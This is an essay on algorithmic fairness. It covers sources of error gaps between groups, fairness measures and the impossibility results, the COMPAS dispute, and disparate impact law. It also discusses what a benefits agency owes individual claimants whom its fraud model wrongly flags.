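B, V and N are what bias, variance and unpredictability contribute to the average error in groups 0 and 1. (For yes-or-no decisions, the formula includes the adjustments that Domingos worked out.) Suppose A's mean squared error is 29, made up of 16 from bias, 4 from variance and 9 from unpredictability, while B's is 50, made up of 16, 25 and 9. The gap of 21 comes entirely from variance. Chen and colleagues recommend a different repair for each part:

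- A difference in bias suggests that the type of model is too rigid to fit both groups, as when a straight line has to approximate a curve. The developers should try a better type.
- A difference in variance often means that the training data include too few people from one group, so the developers should collect more.
- A difference in unpredictability means that the recorded facts are less informative about one group. The developers should look for more informative ones.

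Many developers force the model to have equal error rates across groups. Chen and colleagues prove that if unpredictability differs between the groups, even the best possible model will have a gap in error rates. Without new information, developers can close that gap only by adding bias or variance. In practice, that can mean making worse predictions for the group that is easier to predict. Chen and colleagues think this is hard to justify in medicine, where it could involve randomizing some patients' severity scores.

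The heating example shows that whether an error counts as bias or unpredictability depends on what we count as known. No prediction from income alone can be more accurate than the model's, so its four-point errors look like unpredictability. But Chen and colleagues compare a model with the best prediction that also uses each person's group, and by that standard the errors are bias. A more flexible model would remove them only if it used group membership, which American lending law, for example, prohibits for race and sex. Recording heating costs would remove the errors whether we call them bias or unpredictability.

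They tried the method on three datasets, using models that were standard in 2018. In the first, a random forest predicted which of 32,561 people in census data earned more than $50,000. It missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. The gap between these rates shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000, and they estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. The gap was especially wide among managers, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. They suggested that finer categories of managerial job might narrow it.

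The second model used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict which of 25,879 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Among cancer patients, its error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Differences in death rates can't fully explain such gaps, because about 10% to 11% of both Black and Hispanic patients died, yet the model's error rates for the two groups were very different. The third model predicted the ratings in book reviews and did worse on reviews of books by women. The paper estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap completely.

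These results support the advice about variance better than the advice about unpredictability. The researchers observed gaps shrinking as they trained on more of the data, although they extrapolated the figures for unlimited data. They didn't collect any new facts about managers or patients, so they couldn't show that doing so would help.

A planner also has to decide how much data to collect from each group. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyse a single linear model that serves two groups and show that limited data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. If the groups are similar, it is best to sample more cases from the group that has more weight in the planner's objective and more varied characteristics. If the same characteristics predict very different outcomes in the two groups, and the planner has no other source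 of information about those characteristics, the sample sizes should be closer to equal.

### Searching for subgroups with FairTree

Chen and colleagues' method starts with groups specified in advance, whereas *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a way to search for subgroups in which a model does unusually badly. To check whether errors depend on age, for example, the program sorts the test cases from youngest to oldest, subtracts the average error from each person's error, and keeps a running total of the differences. If age makes no difference, the total fluctuates around zero. If the model underestimates everyone under 25, the total falls steadily until that age and then climbs back, and the turning point shows where to divide the sample.

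The program treats the result as significant if the total, suitably scaled, ever gets further from zero than it would by chance in 5% of cases. It then subtracts each subgroup's average error and runs the same test on the squares of the remaining errors, to check whether they are more spread out at some ages than at others. It builds a tree of subgroups by repeating both tests within each subgroup. The first test keeps the errors' signs, so it can detect errors of +4 and −4 that cancel out overall.

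In simulations, the program correctly identified a pure difference in bias 89% of the time and a pure difference in spread 83% of the time. Debelak also planted two faults in a model's predictions for about 9,000 people from the census data that Chen and colleagues had used: a constant error for everyone under 25 and random error for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. The program found both faults but labelled each as a mixture of bias and variance. Debelak attributes this to the large sample, in which even trivial differences are statistically significant. A slower version, which shuffles people between groups to see what chance would produce, labelled both correctly, but it had missed many of the faults in the simulations.

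FairTree's "variance" is how widely one model's errors are spread within a subgroup. Because the program never retrains the model, this spread mixes variance between retrained models with unpredictability, and it can also include systematic errors that differ from person to person. Debelak suggests that a wide spread often means there is too little good data about the subgroup. It could also mean that the subgroup's outcomes are hard to predict from the recorded facts, in which case more data of the same kind would help little. An analyst could check by retraining the model on several resampled datasets and seeing how much each person's prediction changes.

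### Where an error comes from and whom it wrongs

The split does not show who bears an error. The skewed and fixed-error systems have identical rows in the table, although the skewed system wrongly flags three times as many honest people in B as in A. Squaring also treats an overestimate the same as an underestimate, but a claimant who needs 60 points of support and gets 62 has no reason to complain. Chen and colleagues assume that the gaps they study are discriminatory, and acknowledge that in some fields they may not be.

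A large share of unpredictability does not excuse the agency either. No model could have done better with the same file, but the agency decided what went into it. An honest claimant might reply that one phone call would have cleared things up. Whether the agency owed them that call depends on what the call would have cost and what the claimant stood to lose, and the equation includes neither.

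## Bias against groups: measures, evidence and remedies

If the agency uses the skewed system, 60 of the 80 honest people whom a phone call might have cleared belong to group B. Some common measures of B's disadvantage make it look small or miss it.

### Five measures and a rule of thumb

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets a particular decision, such as a flag or a payment, whether or not the decision was right. The false positive rate and precision depend on who was honest, and so does the false negative rate, which is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses. The skewed system has these results:

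| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate for flags | 100 of 500 (20%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |
| Selection rate for payments | 400 of 500 (80%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 400 (5%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| False negative rate | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Precision | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 140 (57%) |

The fifth measure, calibration, applies to scores. A system is calibrated within groups if every score matches the actual frequency of the trait in each group, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have the trait in both A and B. Suppose the agency tells its staff that any flagged claim has a 67% chance of being fraudulent. That figure is right for flagged claims as a whole, but too low for A and too high for B.

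Since 1978, American regulators have used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a hiring procedure deserves a closer look if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. The agency's skewed system passes if we apply the rule to payments, where the ratio is 72/80, or 0.90, even though it wrongly flags honest members of B three times as often. It fails if we apply the rule to flags, where the ratio is 20/28, or 0.71.

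Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that the rule is not a legal test of discrimination. They call it crude because it misses some practices that need scrutiny and flags others that don't. An employer who hires five of ten men and three of ten women fails it, because the ratio of the two hiring rates is 0.6, below the required 0.8. Hiring two more women would have made the rates equal. A perfect fraud detector would also fail if 10% of group A and 40% of group B were fraudulent, since payments would continue for 90% of A and 60% of B.

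### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerns COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk from 1 to 10 relative to other offenders and does not use their race. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, gives the error rates behind ProPublica's report:

| Error | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but scored as dangerous | 44.9% | 23.5% |
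| Reoffended, but scored as not dangerous | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Northpointe, which sold the tool, accepted that the error rates differed but said ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, so a judge who relied on the score would not overestimate the risk of either group. The tool was also about equally accurate overall for both groups.

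ProPublica's figures matter most to a defendant who would not have reoffended and wants to know the chance of a harmful mistake, while Northpointe's matter most to a judge, who knows the score but not yet what the defendant will do. Even a better tool might not satisfy both.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that this is usually impossible. Her result follows from the definitions. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The system correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If its precision is PPV (short for positive predictive value), there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who lack the trait gives the false positive rate:

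FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, the false positive rate depends only on the base rate and rises with it. Suppose precision is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. If 50% of the first group is fraudulent, the system catches 300 of the 500 frauds and also flags 200 of the 500 honest people, a false positive rate of 40%. If 30% of the second group is fraudulent, it catches 180 of the 300 frauds and flags 120 of the 700 honest people, a false positive rate of 17%.

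The agency could try to lower the first group's rate to 17% while still catching 300 frauds. It would then wrongly flag about 86 people in that group, and precision there would rise to 78%. A flag would be stronger evidence of fraud in the first group than in the second, which is the kind of difference Northpointe said COMPAS avoided.

Equal precision and equal error rates conflict only when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Fraud is equally common in A and B, so Chouldechova's result doesn't justify the skewed system. The fixed-error system has equal precision and equal error rates across the two groups, and it makes the same total number of errors as the skewed one.

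*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the result to the whole distribution of scores. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can meet any two of three conditions: the groups have the same distribution of scores, they have the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and a given score goes with the same frequency of the outcome in both groups. The first and third conflict because, if both groups have the same scores in the same proportions and each score goes with the same frequency of fraud, fraud must be equally common in both.

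Their main theorem is broader. If the data on two groups differ at all, a system that passes any finite checklist of group criteria will still violate some other criterion, even if the base rates are equal. They conclude that no such checklist can certify fairness. But the theorem allows criteria that nobody would care about, such as equal average surname length. It shows that passing a checklist can't prove two groups alike in every respect, and a critic still has to explain why the remaining difference is unfair.

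### A fair predictor with unequal error rates

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) uses an example with coins to argue that most of the conflicting criteria are not requirements of fairness. Many writers had instead taken the impossibility results to mean that some unfairness is inevitable.

Everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. A predictor reads the label, uses it as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten have 0.6 and ten have 0.4. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The other measures are not:

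| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Overall errors | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The predictor ignores the rooms, and no other predictor could do better. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to even odds. Hedden considers 11 criteria and concludes that a system can violate all but one of them without being unfair to anyone because of their group. The exception is calibration within groups, which this predictor satisfies because a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either room.

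The argument is valid for its purpose, because one fair system that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require it. It also makes the skewed system harder to judge. Suppose the model gives each of the 100 people it flags in A a score of 0.8 and each of the 140 it flags in B a score of 0.57, with accurate low scores for everyone else. These scores are calibrated within both groups, and a single threshold of 0.5 produces exactly the 20 wrong flags in A and the 60 in B. So we can't tell from the totals alone whether the system violates the one criterion that Hedden keeps. We would also need to know why it is harder in B to tell honest people from fraudulent ones using their files.

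Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the usual reason for requiring calibration, which is that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups at once. In Hu's example, Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20. The system is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. We can't say what Emily's 8 means until we know which group to put her in, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

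Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group. Statisticians can check calibration in many overlapping groups, which generally improves the predictions, but Hu argues that this doesn't guarantee that two people's scores mean the same thing. And anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up the risk directly and wouldn't need calibration.

A defender of calibration could instead make a claim about groups, that calibration by race at least ensures that judges who take scores at face value won't systematically overestimate the risk of Black defendants. That seems a good reason to want it. But then calibration protects individuals only on average, as equal false positive rates do, so it is no longer obvious why it should be the only criterion we keep.

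Lippert-Rasmussen argues against calibration as a test of fairness with an example about hiring. Because of past sexism, 180 of 500 male applicants are qualified, but only 20 of 500 female applicants are. A committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 (84%) are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27%) are qualified. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most of us would see no unfair bias against men here, even though an approved woman is much less likely to be qualified than an approved man, and asks why a court's algorithm should be different.

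This is a strong case against requiring equal precision, but Hedden had already rejected that requirement. The committee gives only a yes or no, while Hedden's criterion concerns probabilities. The example would refute Hedden only if the committee announced that every approved applicant had the same probability of being qualified, say the overall figure of 69%, and we also found that fair to the men.

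### What unequal error rates are evidence of

Hedden allows that a violation may be some evidence of unfairness, and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives that evidence more weight. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that Northpointe's measure concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness is usually about what we do. A doctor may be nearly certain that a baby who slept in a room with a bat does not have rabies and still recommend the injections, because a missed case would be fatal. How to act depends on the harm of each mistake as well as its probability.

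Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. An airport that searches many harmless passengers to avoid missing one terrorist accepts a high ratio. A criminal court that would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person needs a low one. In ProPublica's figures, the ratio for COMPAS is 1.6 for Black defendants (44.9/28.0) and 0.5 for white defendants (23.5/47.7). The tool's balance of errors seems closer to the airport's for Black defendants and to the court's for white defendants.

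Hellman warns that this appearance can mislead, because the ratio also depends on who is in each group. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met, a court would free far more of them than if the police had arrested only strong suspects, even with the same standard of proof. The ratio can also mislead when base rates are equal. In Hedden's coin example, it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the predictor uses the same threshold in both.

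Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate, especially if the worse-off group has suffered discrimination. The data may be wrong, as when the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, or they may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. If people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them adds to the harm of a past wrong, which Hellman calls compounding injustice.

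*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a test for such cases, which asks whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. If it would not, punishing people based on it is more troubling. The paper finds that a predictive policing algorithm fails the test and a camera-based system passes. But the test may be too lenient for the agency. Suppose that cash income is a sign of fraud, and many honest people in B are paid in cash because banks have refused them accounts. Without the banks' discrimination, cash income would probably be an even better sign of fraud, since fewer people would have an innocent reason for it. The evidence would then pass the test even though honest members of B lose payments because of how the banks treated them.

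In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue that unfairness lies in how much the decision-maker cares about people in each group, which affects the thresholds it applies to them. Suppose the agency thinks stopping an honest person's payment is four times as bad as missing a fraud when the claimant is in A, but only equally bad when the claimant is in B. It will then flag people in A when their probability of fraud is above 0.8, and people in B when it is above 0.5. Honest members of B could fairly resent that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they also use the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unequal concern.

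An agency's thresholds also don't reliably show whether it cares equally about different groups. Losing a payment may harm members of B more because they have less in savings. The philosopher Robert Long argues that decision-makers should then use different thresholds, so an agency that cared equally about everyone would need stronger evidence before it stopped a payment to someone in B. A single threshold doesn't prove equal concern either if the agency never bothered to collect good information about B.

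Lazar and Stone (2023) focus mainly on that neglect in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*. They hold that a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately reducing it for advantaged ones. Societies often design their measuring instruments around people who are already better off. Some exam-monitoring software, for example, works worse for people with darker skin, partly because of how cameras handle light. People who build models in such a society have a reason to put accuracy for disadvantaged groups first. Poor performance for these groups is a worse wrong if it comes from past injustice or if a powerful institution adopts the model.

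Lazar and Stone can accept Hedden's verdict on the coins. Nothing is at stake in the two rooms, neither has a history of oppression, and the difference in errors is an innocent statistical accident. They deny that the verdict applies to cases without those features. This seems right, and it suggests asking whether B is disadvantaged in the skewed system's case, and whether the agency could have predicted better for B without an unreasonable burden. The fixed-error system catches as many frauds with 20 fewer wrong flags in B and 20 more in A. If B is disadvantaged, the skewed system probably fails Lazar and Stone's test. If A and B were people with odd and even birthdays, the same gap would be much less troubling.

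### What an auditor needs to know

To measure any of this, an auditor has to know each person's group. Many organisations don't record race and have to guess it, for example from names and addresses. If the guess is wrong for a fifth of the people in each of the agency's groups, the measured false positive rates under the skewed system will be about 7% and 13%, so a threefold difference will look less than twofold.

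The comparison also needs a justification. Comparing honest people in A with honest people in B makes sense because neither group has done anything to deserve a flag. Other comparisons are disputed. If a bank rejects more Black applicants than white ones because the Black applicants have lower incomes, an auditor could compare all applicants or only those with equal incomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Fabian Beigang to match people who differ only in the trait in question. But Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that some of the differences matching would remove are part of what it means to belong to the group. A hiring model that rewards a mathematics degree may not be blind to sex if society steers boys towards mathematics and girls away from it.

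Poor outcome data can hide a real disparity or create a false one. Suppose investigators confirm all the fraud in B but only half of it in A, because they check A less carefully. The undetected frauds in A count as honest. The skewed system then appears to flag 60 of 450 honest people in A (13%) and 60 of 400 in B (15%), so the disparity nearly disappears. The fixed-error system, which treats the groups alike, appears to flag 80 of 450 in A (18%) and 40 of 400 in B (10%). An auditor who trusted these records would wrongly conclude that the fixed-error system is biased against A and that the skewed system is not biased.

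Finally, the auditor needs enough cases. With only 40 honest people from each group, we would expect two wrong flags in A and six in B. The standard deviation of the difference is about 2.6, so a gap of four could easily be due to chance. With all 400 from each group, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The strength of the test depends on the number of honest people the auditor has from the smaller group, which may be low even if the agency handles thousands of claims.

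### Disparate impact and indirect discrimination

In American employment law, workers can challenge a neutral practice that disproportionately harms one race or sex, even if the employer meant no harm. The Supreme Court recognised such "disparate impact" claims in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and can still lose if it refuses an alternative that serves the same purpose with less disparity. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement as little priority as possible, but workers can still sue because an executive order can't repeal a statute. People on benefits are in a weaker position. Title VI of the same Act covers programmes that receive federal money, but the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001)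 that private individuals can't use it to sue over disparate impact.

The equivalent in EU law is indirect discrimination. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 forbids neutral criteria that put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the criteria serve a legitimate aim and are appropriate and necessary. It sets no numerical threshold such as four-fifths, and it covers social security as well as employment. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the agency must prove there was none. If A and B were ethnic groups, the agency would struggle to show that the skewed system was necessary, because the fixed-error system catches just as many frauds without the disparity.

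### Repairing the system

If the past decisions in the training data are unreliable, the agency should correct them first. It could investigate a random sample of claims from each group equally thoroughly and train the model on the results. Courts can't check directly who has committed a crime, but they can choose a better substitute for that information. Hellman cites a proposal by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson to predict only arrests for serious violent crime, which are probably a more reliable sign of offending than arrests in general. But better labels don't remove a real difference in base rates or the injustice that may have caused it, and they don't help if the files contain too little information about B.

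Another remedy is to change the threshold for one group. Suppose the 140 people flagged in B consist of 80 with a score of 0.75, of whom 60 are fraudulent, and 60 with a score of 0.33, of whom 20 are fraudulent. If the agency raises B's threshold to 0.5, it will wrongly flag only 20 honest people in B, the same number as in A. It will also catch 60 frauds in B instead of 80, so the false negative rate in B will be 40%, twice the rate in A. The change spares 40 honest people but misses 20 more frauds, which is worthwhile if stopping an honest payment is more than half as bad as missing a fraud. But if the agency believes that, it shouldn't stop payments at a score of 0.33 in A either. Unless the harms differ between the groups, it has a better case for raising the threshold for everyone.

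In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed equalising error rates by combining separate thresholds with random changes to some decisions. The agency could, for instance, cancel two-thirds of the flags in B at random. That would also reduce the wrong flags there to about 20, but it would catch only about 27 of the 100 frauds and make some people's payments depend on chance. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) examines the moral case for both techniques. A later version of the paper, *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022), argues that whether a distribution of outcomes is fair depends on what caused the inequality, how much the outcome matters to people, and what claim they have to the benefit. The law may rule out separate thresholds. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited American employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes on employment tests.

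The agency can avoid separate thresholds by choosing a less discriminatory model. Replacing the skewed system with the fixed-error one would eliminate the gap between the groups without reducing the number of frauds caught. But 80 honest people would still lose a payment every year, now because their account numbers end in 7.

More accurate predictions could reduce the wrong flags in both groups. Hellman suggests letting a model use race or sex to decide how much weight to give other facts. Unstable housing, for example, may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones, and a model that can't distinguish the groups will count it equally against both. Hellman argues that American law doesn't always forbid this use of race or sex, though many developers assume it does. The gain depends on having facts that predict well for the disadvantaged group, as Chen and colleagues'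 work on unpredictability also suggests.

Sometimes it is better to change something other than the prediction. Hedden gives the analogy of a charge for driving in a city centre at rush hour, which takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. A government could keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes. Similarly, the benefits agency could keep its model and continue to pay flagged claimants until an investigator had reviewed the file. An honest person in B would still be three times as likely to face a review, but would no longer lose a payment because of a flag alone.

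Aiming at equality between groups is risky because an agency can achieve it by treating the better-off group worse, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose the agency keeps the skewed system but adds 40 honest people from A to the list, so that it wrongly flags 60 in each group. Every measure is now the same for both groups. The system flags 28% of each, with a false positive rate of 15%, a false negative rate of 20% and precision of 57%. But total errors rise from 120 to 160, and nobody in B is better off.

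One could defend the change on the grounds that B no longer suffers the insult of worse treatment, or that the agency will fix its system sooner once A's members start to complain. The second argument might have some force if A were much more influential than B, but the agency could make that repair without first harming 40 more people. The insult matters too, but it is hard to see how an honest person in B who has lost a payment gains much when a stranger in A also loses one. Lazar and Stone's principle avoids the problem because it requires better performance for the disadvantaged group, which levelling down does not provide. The new list, with its 120 honest people, would pass an audit that checked only for gaps.

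## Whether a mistake wrongs a person when no group is worse off

An honest claimant whose account number ends in 7 loses a payment every time the agency runs the fixed-error system. The system wrongly flags 40 honest people in A and 40 in B, so the claimant can't say that their group fares worse. The agency might reply that every screening system makes mistakes, that this one is right about 880 claimants in 1,000, and that somebody had to be among the other 120. Whether this reply is good depends on what the agency owed the claimant.

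### Claims that need no comparison

The claimant still has a non-comparative complaint. Joel Feinberg wrote in 1974 that what a person is due in such cases is "determined independently of that of other people" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An innocent defendant, for example, is due an acquittal whatever happens in other trials.

Levelling down can remove a comparative complaint but never a non-comparative one. If the agency stopped the payments of all 800 honest claimants, none of them could complain of doing worse than another honest claimant, but the number who could complain that the agency had withheld what it owed them would rise from 80 to 800.

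Some writers use "fairness" only for comparative complaints and call the others matters of justice. For them, "You were wrong about me" alleges an injustice, which is no less serious than unfairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, justice concerns what people can demand rather than what they can only ask for as charity, and an agent who denies people their due wrongs them. Injustice requires an agent, so a talented person's early death from cancer isn't strictly an injustice. But an official who negligently fails to provide the help a person was supposed to get commits one, even without meaning to.

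The kind of complaint does matter in practice. American constitutional law handles comparative complaints mainly under the equal protection clause and non-comparative ones mainly under the due process clause. An auditor told to check only for fairness between groups will have no reason to look for people like the honest claimant.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the whole field neglects wrongs that don't depend on a gap between groups. Suppose ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. A defendant of any race could still object that the state should not lock people up for crimes they have not committed, or that it gave the defendant no real chance to understand and challenge the score. Narayanan leaves these objections unsettled and argues that comparisons between groups have drawn attention away from them, because such comparisons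 give statisticians a tidy problem, lawyers an established body of law and journalists a story that readers grasp at once. Companies also found bias audits less threatening than demands for deeper reform.

Narayanan is giving a former insider's account, not a survey of the literature, and acknowledges that plenty of people work on the other questions. But the example of hiring software is persuasive. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its product can predict who will do a job well.

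### Three complaints about accuracy

People who object to a system's mistakes may be making any of three complaints, which are open to different people.

One objection is that the system is too inaccurate to use on anyone. Narayanan describes a test of Retorio, a tool that assesses job applicants on video. It gave the same video a much higher score when the testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Any applicant could object to such an assessment, including one who got the job. It is harder to say how accurate a system has to be. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, raises the question without offering a figure. It reports that typical models in use score between 0.7 and 0.8 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who has the trait above a random person who lacks it. A coin toss would score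 0.5. A child protection agency whose model scored 0.75 would rank a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order, and some of those mistakes could separate children from harmless parents.

A person can also complain that the system is wrong about them, even if it is accurate overall. Under the fixed-error system, both the 80 honest people who lose a payment and the 40 fraudulent claimants it misses could say this, though the second group is unlikely to.

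People can also complain that the agency could have avoided the error at reasonable cost. Deleting account numbers from the model would cost almost nothing. Suppose the agency instead kept the model but telephoned all 240 flagged claimants before stopping any payments, at £10 a call, and this cleared 60 of the 80 honest ones. The calls would cost £2,400, or £40 for each person cleared. If a stopped payment costs a claimant £400 in late fees and borrowing, not calling is hard to defend. But if the agency could clear the last 20 only by spending £2,000 to investigate each of the 180 people still flagged, it would spend £18,000 for each person cleared, and the 20 would have a much weaker complaint.

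The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that decision-makers may work from limited information when gathering more would not be worth it. The textbook chapter accepts that some limit is necessary but points out that automation often stops people from volunteering facts they could easily supply. A person can tell a loan officer that their credit file contains an error, but an online form may have no box for it. The chapter also questions why the decision-maker's weighing of the burdens and benefits should settle the matter, when the people affected may weigh them differently.

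### When a forecast is wrong about someone

The honest claimant can prove with the right documents that the agency stopped a payment to someone entitled to it. This doesn't refute the score, since a third of flagged claims are honest.

With a forecast, there may be no such proof. Suppose a court detains 100 defendants before trial, each with an accurately estimated 70% risk of reoffending. About 30 of them would not have reoffended if released, but nobody will ever know which 30. Cen and Raghavan make the same point in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) about defendants who are refused bail and so can't prove that they would have turned up for trial. A mistaken release is much easier to see, because the police may arrest the defendant again. A court that learned only from the mistakes it could see would probably become too harsh.

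The complaint "You were wrong about me" is harder to justify if the law allows a court to detain people because they are dangerous. A defendant who would not have reoffended may still have been a 70% risk on the best evidence anyone had, so the complaint needs some other basis. The file may have contained a false record, or the court may have ignored a fact that would have lowered the score. The defendant may instead mean that a 70% risk isn't enough to justify detaining anybody, in which case the 70 in every 100 such defendants who would have reoffended have the same complaint.

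To find out how high the risk would have to be, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents thought even a short time in jail was very bad. Narayanan reports that Stevenson and Mayson therefore concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to detain. He says of such comparisons in general that other methods might give different answers. But if Stevenson and Mayson's answer is roughly right, the court wronged all 100 defendants, even though every score was accurate and no group was worse off.

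### What a lender or employer owes an applicant

Suppose a bank uses a similar model to screen loan applications, and the model turns down a reliable borrower whose account number ends in 7. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an isolated decision like this does not wrong the borrower, even if it is arbitrary.

They first ask what "arbitrary" could mean here. Because the model follows a fixed rule, the most plausible meaning is that the decision fails to serve the bank's aim of lending to people who will repay, rather than that it is haphazard. A single mistake doesn't establish such a failure. Every screening tool makes mistakes, and a bank that uses the best tool available is pursuing its aim sensibly even when it turns down a good borrower. The borrower would have to show that the evidence favoured a different tool.

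Suppose the borrower can show that. The bank would have earned £300 in interest on the loan, and it could have found many more such borrowers by deleting one column of its data. The bank has been inefficient, but its owner is the one who lost the £300. The bank wronged the borrower only if it owed it to the borrower to make more money, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think it did. They give similar grounds for rejecting the appeal to treating like cases alike.

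Creel and Hellman allow exceptions. If a bank promised to lend to everyone above a certain income, it wrongs an applicant who meets that criterion but is rejected on other grounds. It may also wrong an applicant who relied on a criterion it only advertised, though they are less sure about that. Racial discrimination wrongs applicants even when it is profitable. They also object when the same error shuts a person out of borrowing altogether. They argue that the wrong in these cases does not lie in the arbitrariness itself.

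They seem right that a duty to the borrower can't come from the bank's interests, but it could come from the borrower's. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* replies that when a decision matters enough to the people affected, even a private company has to be able to justify how it decides, out of respect for their interests. Few of us would tolerate an employer that chose its staff by flipping a coin or by the colour of their trainers, even though the applicants could try somewhere else.

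Creel and Hellman could answer that we dislike such employers because a silly criterion often hides a prejudice, or because other employers might adopt it too. But they also accept that people should consider the interests of those their actions affect, so the disagreement is about how much care this requires. A bank that merely uses the second-best model doesn't seem to have wronged anybody. But if an applicant is about to lose a home and the bank refuses to open a letter, already on its desk, that would correct the mistake, it has treated the applicant's interests as if they didn't matter.

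Narayanan has a different objection to hiring software, which is that it demeans applicants by making them perform for a machine and guess what will earn a high score. Creel and Hellman's argument doesn't refute this objection, because the objection concerns how the employer treats people during the assessment. For the same reason, the objection isn't about error, and an applicant whom the software assessed correctly would have been demeaned just as much.

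### How much accuracy the state owes

The benefits agency can't use Creel and Hellman's argument, because an honest claimant has a legal right to the payment, while a borrower has no right to a loan. The claimant also can't go to a rival agency. The textbook chapter cites this monopoly as the reason American law often requires the government, but not private companies, to have a rational basis for its decisions.

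A right to the payment doesn't determine how hard the agency must try to avoid mistakes. The legal philosopher Dworkin (1985), in *A Matter of Principle*, considers this question for criminal trials. He distinguishes the "bare harm" of a punishment, such as pain and lost liberty, from its "moral harm", the further injury of suffering it unjustly. If a community executes someone old and very ill whom it wrongly believes to be a traitor, the bare harm may be small, but the moral harm is great. The moral harm is just as great if nobody ever discovers the mistake.

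Dworkin then imagines a society that never knowingly convicts an innocent person but designs its trials by a cost-benefit analysis that counts only bare harm. This society is morally inconsistent. It must think moral harm is important, or it would frame innocent people whenever that was useful enough. Yet it treats the accidental conviction of an innocent person as if it involved no moral harm.

The opposite policy would put avoiding moral harm before everything else. The state could then never improve a road while it could still make trials more accurate, for instance by using juries of 25 instead of 12. Hardly anyone wants this, and in our own lives we accept some risk of injustice for modest gains, such as when we sign a contract or trust a friend.

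Dworkin concludes that nobody has a right to the most accurate procedure possible, but that everyone has two more limited rights. In its procedures, the state must give the risk of moral harm its proper weight, and it must give that risk the same weight as it does in the rest of the law. A court that decided cases by flipping a coin would clearly violate the right to proper weight. In less extreme cases, people will disagree about the proper weight. The right to consistency is then more useful, because a claimant can appeal to standards the state already applies elsewhere.

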